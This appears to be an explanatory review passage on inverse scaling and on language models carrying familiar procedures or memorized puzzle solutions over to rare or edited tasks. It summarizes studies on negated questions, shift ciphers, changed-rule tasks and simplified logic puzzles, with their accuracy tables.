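Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues tested models on the ordinary questions and, separately, on telling them from negated ones. As models got larger, accuracy on the ordinary questions rose fairly steadily, while the ability to tell the two kinds apart stayed near chance and then jumped. The table compares their measurements with the formula's results, taking *n* from the second test and rescaling it so that guessing counts as zero. The Text Series models are versions of GPT-3 with further training.

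| Model | Ordinary questions (%) | Telling the two kinds apart (%) | Negated questions, from the formula (%) | Negated questions, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci | 76 | 53 | 27 | 33 |
| Text Series davinci | 88 | 51 | 14 | 31 |
| Text Series davinci-v2 | 94 | 95 | 85 | 56 |
| Text Series davinci-v3 | 95 | 99 | 93 | 71 |

The formula puts all four models on the correct side of one half, but some of its predicted scores are far off. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues intend it to explain the shape of a trend, not to predict exact scores. The error for davinci-v2 is still informative. When asked to, that model could tell a negated question from an ordinary one 95 percent of the time, yet it answered only 56 percent of negated questions correctly. A hint in the prompt raised this to 88 percent, so the model already had most of the ability it needed but often didn't use it. The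 three stages leave this out because they cover only what a model can and cannot do.

The questions may account for part of the gap. The researchers used 100, drawn from a larger version of NeQA and from sources where performance on the ordinary questions clearly improved with model size, so that the trends would be easier to see. Some have doubtful answers, and even a model that understood negation perfectly would lose points on them. For example, one question about what crying is not part of has the options "life" and "love", and "love" is marked correct.

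A further experiment varied how often negation occurred in training. The researchers trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on short review sentences, each with an added statement, such as that the sentence "does suggest" or "does not suggest" something good. When 0.01 percent of the statements were negated, larger models did worse at completing negated statements. At 0.1 percent, performance fell and then rose with model size, and at 1 percent it rose throughout. Training for three passes through the data instead of one also moved the trend towards improvement with size. The models were small and the sentences artificial, but the experiment varied the frequency of negation directly. Its results suggest that the decline depends on how rarely negation appears in training as well as on model size.

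### Recovery at larger scale

If the three-stage account is right, performance on some of the contest's tasks should stop falling and start rising in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on all eleven tasks. Its largest version took about five times as much training computation as any model in the original contest. Six tasks showed U-shaped scaling, one improved throughout, and four kept getting worse, including Pattern Match Suppression and Redefine.

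| Task (% correct) | PaLM 1B | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

Sig Figs fits the three stages well. NeQA does too, except that its score doesn't fully recover to the smallest model's level. Wei and colleagues count six tasks as U-shaped, but the largest PaLM beat the smallest on only two of them, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect (a task about judging bets by their odds instead of their outcomes). With only four model sizes, the evidence for a recovery is often a single data point, and Wei and colleagues caution that U-shaped scaling doesn't mean a task is solved.

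The smallest PaLM didn't score near chance on the other two tasks, although the explanation predicts that small models guess. It scored 4.8 percent on Pattern Match Suppression, so it could already continue an alternating pattern and there was no guessing stage to observe. On Redefine it scored 71.5 percent, well above chance. Small models may repeat the start of "462" because it has just appeared in the prompt, as they may repeat "heavy" in Memo Trap. If so, the decline on Redefine would begin from a shortcut that happens to give the right answer, instead of from guessing.

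Training computation alone doesn't determine a model's stage either. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's weights but trained on about four times as much text, so the two used almost the same amount of computation. Gopher nevertheless fell well below chance on Sig Figs, while Chinchilla stayed near chance. A score near one half is also ambiguous, because a model that does the stated task on half the items and the familiar task on the other half gets the same score as one that guesses.

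### What a worked demonstration changes

Wei and colleagues also put one solved example before each question, which gives the model more evidence about which task the user means. In a two-choice test this evidence is indirect, because the example shows only that "A" was correct, and the model has to infer which task makes it correct.

In one version, each question came with a different example drawn at random from the dataset. In the other, every question came with the same example, either alone or with a written explanation of its answer. The table shows the results for the largest PaLM model.

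| Task (% correct) | No example | Random example | Fixed example | Fixed example with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sig Figs | 59.9 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 32.5 |
| NeQA | 40.0 | 52.7 | 61.7 | 89.0 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 0.1 | 24.4 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
| Redefine | 44.1 | 69.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 |

With random examples, all four of the remaining inverse trends became U-shaped or flat. Redefine, for example, stayed between 65 and 69 percent at every size. But with the fixed example, Pattern Match Suppression fell from 2.8 percent in the smallest model to 0.2 percent in the largest, and Wei and colleagues still label it inverse. That example showed six asterisks followed by five "@" signs, then another asterisk as the unexpected ending. It may have been too unlike A, B, A, B to help, whereas random examples would sometimes have been closer to the question.

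Solved examples made some other models worse. McKenzie and colleagues found that they lowered Sig Figs scores in all three model series tested: the plain Anthropic models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues found that on negation, examples lowered the Text Series davinci model's score from 31 to 9 percent but raised davinci-v2's from 56 to 79 percent. Citing earlier research, they suggest that examples teach a model the format of the answers more readily than the rule behind the answers. If so, the formula explains why the same examples can help or hurt. A model that handles the format better but still ignores "not" improves at the familiar task, so its score on the stated task drops further.

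Asking models to show their working helped with negation in both studies, but it lowered the largest PaLM model's score on Sig Figs from 72.8 to 32.5 percent. In those runs the model wrote out its answer, which had to match the correct one exactly, so some of the drop may come from formatting or arithmetic errors rather than the wrong kind of rounding. Wei and colleagues note that someone has to write demonstrations of such working by hand for each task. A user who knows which mistake to expect can often prevent it by wording the request more clearly instead.

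### A strong prior or a distractor task?

McKenzie and colleagues assigned the winning tasks causes that they judged likely. They classified Redefine, along with Memo Trap, as a *strong prior* task and the other three as distractor tasks. They attributed failures on strong prior tasks to information memorized in training, and failures on distractor tasks to an easier skill that the model acquires first.

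This distinction is hard to maintain. Training also makes a model likely to continue an alternating pattern, and using the ordinary value of π is also an easier task than using a new one. Wei and colleagues list a distractor task for all eleven winners, including "Use common definition of symbols" for Redefine, and call both the list and the three-stage hypothesis speculative. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two ideas: inverse scaling may arise when a distractor answer is more probable than the correct one under the training objective.

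The distinction would still be useful if it predicted which tasks recover. McKenzie and colleagues expect performance to recover on distractor tasks, since a capable enough model can do the harder task, but they find strong-prior tasks harder to predict. A larger model might learn when to trust the prompt, or it might rely more heavily on its training. On PaLM, performance turned upwards on two of the four distractor tasks and two of the four strong-prior tasks. That is a small sample from one model series, but it doesn't support using the distinction to predict recovery. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still listed predicting whether a falling curve will reverse as an open problem.

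Measuring the familiar skill separately would help, as it did for NeQA. Wei and colleagues warn that even this is imperfect, because skill at one task can help with the other as well as interfere with it. For instance, understanding an ordinary question is part of answering its negation.

Newer models have been only partly retested. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine of the eleven tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini and found that longer reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The nine included NeQA, Pattern Match Suppression and Redefine, but not Sig Figs. The experiment varied how long each model reasoned, not how much it was trained, so it doesn't show whether accuracy would still fall with more training across a series of today's models.

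## Rare versions of common procedures

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to form acronyms from lists of seven words. It succeeded 76 percent of the time when told to join the first letters, but only 3 percent of the time when told to join the second letters. Both tasks take the same number of steps, but people routinely form acronyms from first letters and almost never from second letters.

McCoy and colleagues had predicted gaps of this kind. In *Embers of Autoregression*, they argue that the job a system developed to do helps predict where it will fail when people use it for something else. They compare language models to the human spine. Humans get back pain partly because they walk on two legs with a body plan that evolved for walking on four. Similarly, language models developed to predict the next word, which is called *autoregression*, and people now ask them to decode ciphers and sort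 lists.

The argument leads to three predictions:

1. Models do worse on rare tasks than on common ones, even when the two are equally complex.
2. Models do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even when the task allows only one answer.
3. Models sometimes do worse when the input is improbable text, but this matters less.

The first two follow from practice and from the advantage common text has whenever a model is unsure. The third should apply mainly where a model needs to have seen that particular input before, as with birthdays, which nobody can work out from a name.

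GPT-4's results fit all three. It correctly reversed a list of words 97 percent of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence, but 53 percent when the result was a scrambled one. When asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that occurs more often in text. The probability of the input made little difference on most tasks, but GPT-4 gave the correct birthdays for 99 percent of the most-mentioned public figures and 23 percent of the least-mentioned.

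McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. So they used the same plain kind of prompt for both tasks in each pair and didn't look for the one that worked best.

### The paired tasks

A shift cipher can move letters any number of places along the alphabet. People on internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. Pig Latin moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay". McCoy and colleagues invented a variant, Boar Etruscan, that adds "uv" instead. In the table, the formula with 9/5 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the one with 7/5 has no special use.

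| Common task | Rare task | GPT-4, common (% correct) | GPT-4, rare (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Decode a shift of 2 | 51 | 2 |
| Join first letters | Join second letters | 76 | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33 | 0 |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80 | 32 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Translate into Boar Etruscan | 39 | 13 |

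McCoy and colleagues estimated how common some of these tasks are by counting mentions in C4, a large public collection of web text. They used C4 as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not released. A shift of 13 appeared about 60 times as often as a shift of 2, and alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

Sorting numbers serves as a control because descending order appears in C4 only about one and a half times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 scored 80 and 82 percent on the two tasks, so reversing an order doesn't by itself lower accuracy much. Pig Latin allows a finer comparison because its versions differ only in the syllable they add to words that start with a vowel. Across four versions that people use, GPT-4's accuracy rose with the version's frequency, from 23 to 42 percent.

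GPT-4's scores don't entirely follow how common each shift is. It scored 82 percent on a shift of 1 and 76 percent on a shift of 3, well above its score on 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does, since tutorials tend to use shifts of 1 and 3 and forums tend to use 13. Smaller shifts may also be easier, but that can't be the main reason, because GPT-4 almost always failed on a shift of 2.

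*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used 1,000 items per condition for acronyms and 100 for the other paired tasks. All five models did better on first-letter acronyms and alphabetical order than on the rarer versions of those tasks. In decoding shift ciphers, every model except Gemini 1.0, which could hardly decode anything, had either its highest accuracy or a local peak at a shift of 13. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method.

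### Three ways to get a cipher wrong

These low scores on rare ciphers don't yet show substitution, because several different errors could cause them. Suppose a user asks a model to decode "Uvca jgtg" by shifting each letter back two places.

| What the model does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Shifts back by 2, as asked | Stay here |
| Runs the common procedure and shifts back by 13 | Hipn wtgt |
| Drifts to a likely phrase | "Come back", for example |
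| Miscounts on one letter | "Stay hese", for example |

Only "Hipn wtgt", the answer the more common cipher gives, would be good evidence that the model used that cipher instead of the one requested. "Come back" is wrong under both ciphers and would come from the model's preference for likely text.

Most of the errors that McCoy and colleagues discuss are of this drifting type. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 sometimes answered with famous lines, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Its answers at that shift averaged 68.4 single-character edits from the correct ones, compared with 3.4 for a shift of 13. McCoy and colleagues explain the quotations through their Bayesian argument that the prior determines the output when the model can extract almost nothing from the input.

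With a shift of 2, the errors were closer to the message. One sentence should have read "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time", but GPT-4 gave "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". Seven of the eleven words are right, and a shift of 13 could not have produced them. GPT-4 seems to have recovered the short, common words and filled the gaps with words that suit a prompt about ciphers. The score of 2 percent does not reflect this partial success because it counts only sentences that are entirely correct.

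Drift also happens on common shifts. McCoy and colleagues encoded sentences in rot-13 after replacing one word with an unlikely one of similar spelling, such as "chanted" for "changed". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the likely word more often than they gave the correct one. They may have been reasonably correcting an apparent typo. Such a correction is harder to justify in a sample answer from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), where GPT-4o was asked to shift "udnler coptzh" back by 3 and answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is correct, so GPT-4o was clearly using the right shift, but it turned the first word, which should be "rakibo", into a real one.

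These are selected examples, so they can't rule out that models sometimes ran the common procedure. The final answer could also hide that they did. A model that started to shift by 13 would get gibberish, which it might then turn into a sentence because it tends to produce likely text.

The other tasks are easier to check because the familiar procedure gives a definite answer, which a model following that procedure should output unchanged. The table compares some of the answers that McCoy and colleagues report with those the familiar procedure would have given.

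| Stated task | Correct answer | Common procedure's answer | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the second letters of aplenty, maestro, precept, strayed, figment, megaton, ascetic | PARTIES | AMPSFMA | PLEEGET |
| Multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31 | 490.2 | 622.4 | 457.6 |
| Sort 13 words in reverse alphabetical order (first four shown) | normative, insufferable, illegal, flagrant | archaic, better, big, bountiful | normative, insufferable, illegal, evergreen |
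| Put "in", "of" and "art" into Pig Latin with the ending "yay" | inyay, ofyay, artyay | inay, ofay, artay | inay, ofay, artay |

In the first three rows, GPT-4 attempted the stated task and did it badly. Only the Pig Latin answer matches the more common version, which adds "ay" to words that start with a vowel. But GPT-4 may instead have carried the ending over from the rest of the sentence, since every version adds "ay" to words that start with a consonant. When the prompt asked for the rarer ending "hay", GPT-4 correctly wrote "ofhay" and "arthay" but wrote "inay" instead of "inhay".

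### Checking each letter

A model's written reasoning gives better evidence than its final answer. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode shift ciphers one letter at a time, using all 25 shifts and seven-letter strings that ranged from common words to nonsense. GPT-4 got nothing right at most shifts without written reasoning, but average accuracy rose to 32 percent when it wrote out its steps.

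Miscounting explains part of what remained. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. This would happen if the model risks a slip at each step along the alphabet and can count in either direction, since going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. But accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, although every other shift can be done in fewer steps. Prabhakar and colleagues take the jump as evidence of memorization.

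They also worked out which shift GPT-4 had applied to each letter when the prompt asked for shifts of 20 to 23. They report clusters at the requested shift and at 26 minus that shift. If GPT-4 had been running rot-13, there would have been a cluster at 13. For a shift of 20, the quick method is to go forward six places, and GPT-4 sometimes went back six instead. The same mistake would turn "Uvca jgtg" in the example above into "Wxec livi".

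GPT-4's working also shows drift directly. With a shift of 4 and nonsense strings, it decoded every letter correctly in 21 of 100 cases, but then wrote a different final answer in 14 of those 21. With common words, it decoded every letter correctly in 26 cases and wrote a different final answer in 7 of them. Drift also led to right answers despite errors in the working, but almost only when the answer was a real word. This happened in 34 of 74 flawed attempts at common words and 1 of 79 at nonsense strings.

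GPT-4 got even more help of this kind with rot-13. On common words, 55 of its 84 flawed attempts ended in the right answer. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had memorized how to turn rot-13 text directly into English, and could use this alongside the letters in its working. Rot-13 was therefore easier because it is common, but the results give no sign that this made GPT-4 treat other ciphers as rot-13.

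### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, reached a similar conclusion about frequency with different tasks. They took eleven tasks that usually come with an unstated rule, changed the rule, and told GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 about the change. The changed tasks included programming in an invented version of Python that numbers items from 1 instead of 0, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and drawing objects upside down.

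One task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. In 45 + 36, the units add up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so the units digit is 2, with 1 to carry. The total is 82. A model that added in base 10 instead would answer 81.

A model might fail at this because it hasn't understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each task a *comprehension check*, an easier question that depends on the same rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. The number after 18 is 20, but a model still using base 10 will answer 19.

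GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did much worse under the changed rules. Other models passed less reliably, so some of their failures may come from not understanding the rule. Scores often dropped sharply, though, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most scores on the changed tasks were still better than guessing, so some of what the models had learned carried over.

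A model that passes a check can apply the rule when little else is going on, but it may not keep applying the rule during a longer task. One version of GPT-3 had the same problem. It could recognize negated questions almost perfectly but answered only 56 percent of them correctly.

The drawings are the best evidence of substitution in these studies. Wu and colleagues asked for code that draws an object upside down or rotated, and added a line at the top of the canvas to check comprehension. In the examples they print, GPT-4 moved the line correctly but drew the house and the penguin as they normally appear, which would be correct for the ordinary request. Its cake and unicorn did change, but they were crude or hard to recognize, which looks more like weak skill than substitution.

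The models also did better with the more common of the changed rules. All four added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Wu and colleagues attribute this to bases 8 and 16 appearing much more often in text. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 solved examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between its accuracy in base 10 and in the other bases, but the gains levelled off before the gap closed for bases 9, 11 and 16.

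### Are rare tasks just less practiced?

Lower scores on rare tasks don't by themselves show that models are doing the familiar task instead. The models may have had less practice at the rare tasks, and McCoy and colleagues' first prediction rests on the same idea. Someone who types slowly on a foreign keyboard lacks practice, while someone who gets the wrong letters by pressing the keys where their own keyboard has them is doing the familiar task. Most of the errors on ciphers, acronyms and formulas look like lack of practice, but the upright house and penguin look like the familiar task.

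Wu and colleagues consider a stronger form of the objection, that the results are trivial because any learner does best on what it has seen most. They reply that a learner with a general concept of addition could use it in any base. Similarly, the method that decodes a cipher with a shift of 13 also decodes one with a shift of 2, which takes less counting.

GPT-4 did have a general method of this kind. Prabhakar and colleagues gave it the same shifting task with numbers in place of letters, and it was almost perfect at every shift, so its trouble with rare ciphers wasn't an inability to subtract 2 or 12. But with numbers, the model also doesn't need to know each letter's position in the alphabet, and there is no likely English word it might produce instead of the correct answer. When the researchers kept the letters but listed their positions in the prompt, accuracy improved but was still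 highest at a shift of 13.

Models also seem to benefit more from practice when a task appears in the setting where they practiced it. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the formula with 9/5 and, in one version, told them that it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both models calculated more accurately in that version, although the arithmetic was identical. However, an uninformative opening sentence about returning an answer based on an input also helped, so the familiar setting may not explain all of the improvement.

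Whether two tasks are "equally complex" is also a judgment. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. Transposing a tune may take an additional step if the model first recalls it in its usual key. The comparison between shifts of 2 and 13 is stronger because if either task is easier, it should be the rare one.

Neither study tested people on the items it gave the models. McCoy and colleagues expect people to be less affected than models by how common a task is, because people can follow an explicit method and keep track of where they are. Wu and colleagues think people might also do worse on rare versions under time pressure, but that the difference would disappear if they had time to reason and revise.

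### Reasoning models and later tests

Models that reason at length before answering get something like that extra time. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of their study with a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored about equally on the common and rare versions of all five paired tasks. For example, it was right 100 percent of the time when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 percent of the time when using the second letters.

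Scores this high can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort words that all began with "i", which forces it to compare later letters, and the gap between alphabetical and reverse order came back. They also compared ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12. o1 did about equally well on both when the message was an ordinary sentence, but better on 13 when the message was less probable. The probability of the answer still had a large effect of its own, moving o1's accuracy on ciphers between 47 and 92 percent.

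OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process. The model used far more tokens on the rare versions of the ciphers and acronyms, even where its accuracy was the same. The lengths were nearly identical on the other three pairs. The extra tokens fit lack of practice better than substitution, since a model that ran the common procedure instead would not need more of them.

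*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests adding a strategy for the whole task to the prompt. This improved shift-cipher accuracy most on the less common shifts, possibly because the strategy explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. It also helped weaker reasoning models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at its low setting. At a shift of 10, Llama 3.1 405B improved but GPT-4o got worse. These models are all well behind current ones, so the size of the gap between common and rare versions in today's systems is unclear.

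Running a program avoids most of these difficulties, because code shifts letters by 2 as reliably as by 13. In the journal version of their study, McCoy and colleagues mention that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks in informal trials. Running code should prevent miscounting and drift, as long as the model reports the output faithfully. But it wouldn't prevent substitution, because the model could still write a correct program for the common shift instead of the requested one.

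## Classic logic puzzles edited until they are trivial

Decoding a rare cipher is hard, so GPT-4's low scores may only reflect a lack of practice. That explanation is weaker when the change makes a task much easier. In one well-known puzzle, four people with luggage have to cross a river in a boat that carries 100 kg, and the question is how few crossings they need. Malek and colleagues raised the limit to 300 kg. The people and their luggage weigh 290 kg, so they can all cross at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights correctly and wrote that the total was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all go together "because the boat can only carry 300kg", and answered five crossings.

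The model used the new 300 kg limit but still ferried people back and forth as in the original puzzle. One of its trips carried 170 kg, which was too much for the original boat, so the model hadn't simply taken 300 for a typo and solved the original.

The puzzle is from Unpuzzles, a set of 97 famous logic puzzles and brainteasers, each paired with an edited version. People edited the puzzles by hand, changing as little text as possible while making the answer obvious.

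### Chameleons and football fans

In another of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both change to the third color. Can all the chameleons end up the same color?

The chameleons can't all become the same color. When a purple chameleon meets a yellow one, purple and yellow each lose one and maroon gains two. The difference between purple and yellow stays the same, while maroon gains three on each of the others. Every other meeting works the same way with the colors swapped, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three, and its remainder after division by 3 never changes. If all the chameleons were one color, the other two counts would both be zero, so their difference would be zero, which is a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. None is a multiple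 of 3, so the island can never reach a single color.

The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all 30 turn maroon. The other 17 were already maroon, so all 47 chameleons end up maroon.

In the context-shifted version, there are 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. Each Spurs fan can meet a different Arsenal fan, which leaves everyone supporting Chelsea.

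On the edited chameleon puzzle, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "no" after a faulty argument about remainders. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes", but it also used remainders, which are part of the familiar solution. It showed that an all-maroon island would not break the rule about differences and concluded that the chameleons could all become maroon. That rule can only exclude outcomes, so o1 still needed to show how the chameleons would reach that state.

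The question has only two possible answers, so Gemini's wrong "no" is weak evidence of substitution. Other items provide stronger evidence, such as a puzzle about 100 closed lockers. In the original version, the first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one, and so on for 100 people, and ten lockers end up open. The edited version stops after the second person, which leaves 50 open, but Gemini answered 10 to both.

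### Accuracy on the three versions

Four people marked the answers to the 97 pairs by hand. Malek and colleagues made context-shifted versions for 64 of the pairs, which had numerical or other simple answers that a program could mark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a dash where they report no score.

| Model | Original, 97 pairs | Edited, 97 pairs | Original, 64 pairs | Edited, 64 pairs | Context-shifted, 64 pairs |
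|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | – | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
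| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

On the full set, every model did worse on the edited puzzles than on the originals, although the edited ones are easier. The drop ranged from 13.4 points for o3 to 61.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. (The text of the paper gives a range of 9.1 to 54 points, which doesn't match these scores.) Newer models generally did better. Among OpenAI's models, scores on the edited puzzles rose from 19.6 percent for GPT-4o to 59.8 for o1 and 74.2 for o3. o3 dates from April 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how often current models would fail.

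The scores for the two sets are inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 6 of the 97 originals, but its score of 72 percent on the smaller set means it missed about 18 of those 64. The smaller set's scores must therefore come from different answers or from stricter marking, perhaps by a program that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. Comparing scores within a set is safer than comparing them across the two. Within the smaller set, o3 did about as well on the edited puzzles as on the originals.

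### Traces of the old solution

Four annotators also checked the models' written reasoning for what Malek and colleagues call *context corruption*, meaning assumptions or reasoning steps that a model wrongly carries over from the original puzzle or its solution. In the most extreme cases, which they call *delirium*, the model gives a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's. Malek and colleagues excluded o3 and R1 from this check, since those models often gave only a final answer.

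The reported counts cover all 97 edited puzzles, including some that models got right. The table below covers only the wrong answers, and each model's total can be calculated from its accuracy.

| Model | Wrong answers | Nearly identical to the old solution | Other material from the original | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 | 40 | 33 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 31 | 32 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 26 | 25 | 19 |
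| Gemma 3 27B | 64 | 25 | 29 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 36 | 16 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 14 | 23 | 13 |
| o1 | 39 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 20 | 10 | 6 |

Overall, 45 percent of the wrong answers nearly copy the original puzzle's solution, and another 37 percent contain other material from the original. The near-copies are strong evidence of substitution, because a model that was just bad at easy puzzles would be unlikely to produce the solution to a harder one. The "other material" column is less certain because the annotators had to judge which steps were out of place. o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but more than half of their mistakes were near-copies.

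One of the near-copies given to o1 is based on a famous probability question about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. The original question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, since the second adds a condition. In the edited version, Linda is stated to be active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. o1 described the classic question, explained the rule about added conditions, and chose "bank teller".

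Sometimes a model invents a fact to make the original puzzle's answer fit the edited version. In one edited puzzle, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it, and one is to its left. o1 answered that there were three ducks, as in the original, instead of five. Its explanation was that one of the three ducks was nicknamed "Chicken".

A model may answer a familiar puzzle other than the one that was edited. In one sock puzzle, a man takes socks from a drawer in the dark. The original asks how many he needs to be sure of a black pair, and the edited version asks how many he needs "to have one sock for each foot". The intended answer is two. o1 answered four, which would guarantee a matching pair of some color and is the answer to another common sock puzzle. Counting only the answers that match the original's would miss this answer. The item is also doubtful, because most people who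 want a sock for each foot would like the two to match. Malek and colleagues give 38 as the answer to the original, which is wrong because the man could draw all 38 blue and red socks first. He needs 40.

### Retelling the puzzle

An answer that nearly copies the classic solution shows where the model got it, but not whether the model could have solved the edited puzzle if it hadn't recalled that solution. The context-shifted versions test this by keeping the puzzle's logic and changing its famous wording.

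All nine models scored higher on the retold puzzles than on the edited ones. The gap ranged from 5 points (about three puzzles) for o3 to 19 points (about twelve puzzles) for GPT-4o.

The way Malek and colleagues chose the items probably inflates these gains. They told editors to check that large models still failed on an edited puzzle, and to try another edit if the models solved it. For the context-shifted versions, they had o1 or a Gemini Flash model write a retelling and then solve it, and they asked for a new retelling if the model couldn't. Selecting edited puzzles that models fail and retellings that they solve would produce some difference even if the resemblance to a famous puzzle had no effect. Because the edited puzzles were selected for failure, their low scores also don't show how often models fail on simplified puzzles in general.

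On the other hand, a retelling may not remove the resemblance. If members of two different groups meet and both switch to a third group, the puzzle is still recognizable as the chameleon puzzle, and a model may recall the old solution. The gains would then be smaller than if the resemblance were gone. This might also explain why o1 got 41 percent of the context-shifted problems wrong, even though o1 or a Gemini model had solved each one while creating it.

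A model might overcomplicate a question such as "What is the minimum number of crossings?" because the wording suggests that the answer takes some thought, even when it isn't reproducing a memorized puzzle. A retelling does control for this possible cause. The question in the football version is still whether it is "possible" for everyone to end up with one team, so it sounds about as difficult as the chameleon version, and any expectation of difficulty should affect both.

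### Many variants of a few puzzles

Unpuzzles has one edit per puzzle, while Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 puzzles by hand for *PHANTOM RECALL*, changing numbers or conditions so that the answer changed too. They report that leading models were almost perfect on the originals. On the variants, after three people had checked the answers, o3 scored 59.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3 and GPT-4o 29.5.

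Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. They label o3 "Thinking" and GPT-4o "Non-Thinking", and attribute the difference to chains of reasoning. But the two models also differ in training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The prompt also asked models to write out their reasoning before answering, so GPT-4o had some written reasoning too. A fairer test would run a single model with its extended reasoning switched on and off.

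The scores also don't show how many of the errors were substitutions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that reused solutions and overlong reasoning were the main problems. But in their detailed coding, they sorted the steps of smaller open models by type of logical fault, such as an unsupported assumption or an invalid deduction, and didn't record whether a step came from the original puzzle. Their coding is therefore weaker evidence of substitution than the coding in Unpuzzles.

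Some published answers clearly show a model solving the familiar puzzle instead of the edited one. In a well-known riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room full of gunmen, and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should pick the lions, which will have starved. In the edited version, the lions haven't eaten for three days, but one model still recommended their room because they would be dead or very weak.

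### A prompt against assumptions

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also wrote a longer prompt that told models not to use memorized solutions, assume anything the puzzle left out, or fall back on a "standard" interpretation. Five open models improved with this prompt.

| Model | Ordinary prompt (% correct) | Longer prompt (% correct) | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9 | 35.6 | 7 |
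| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 27.5 | 8 |
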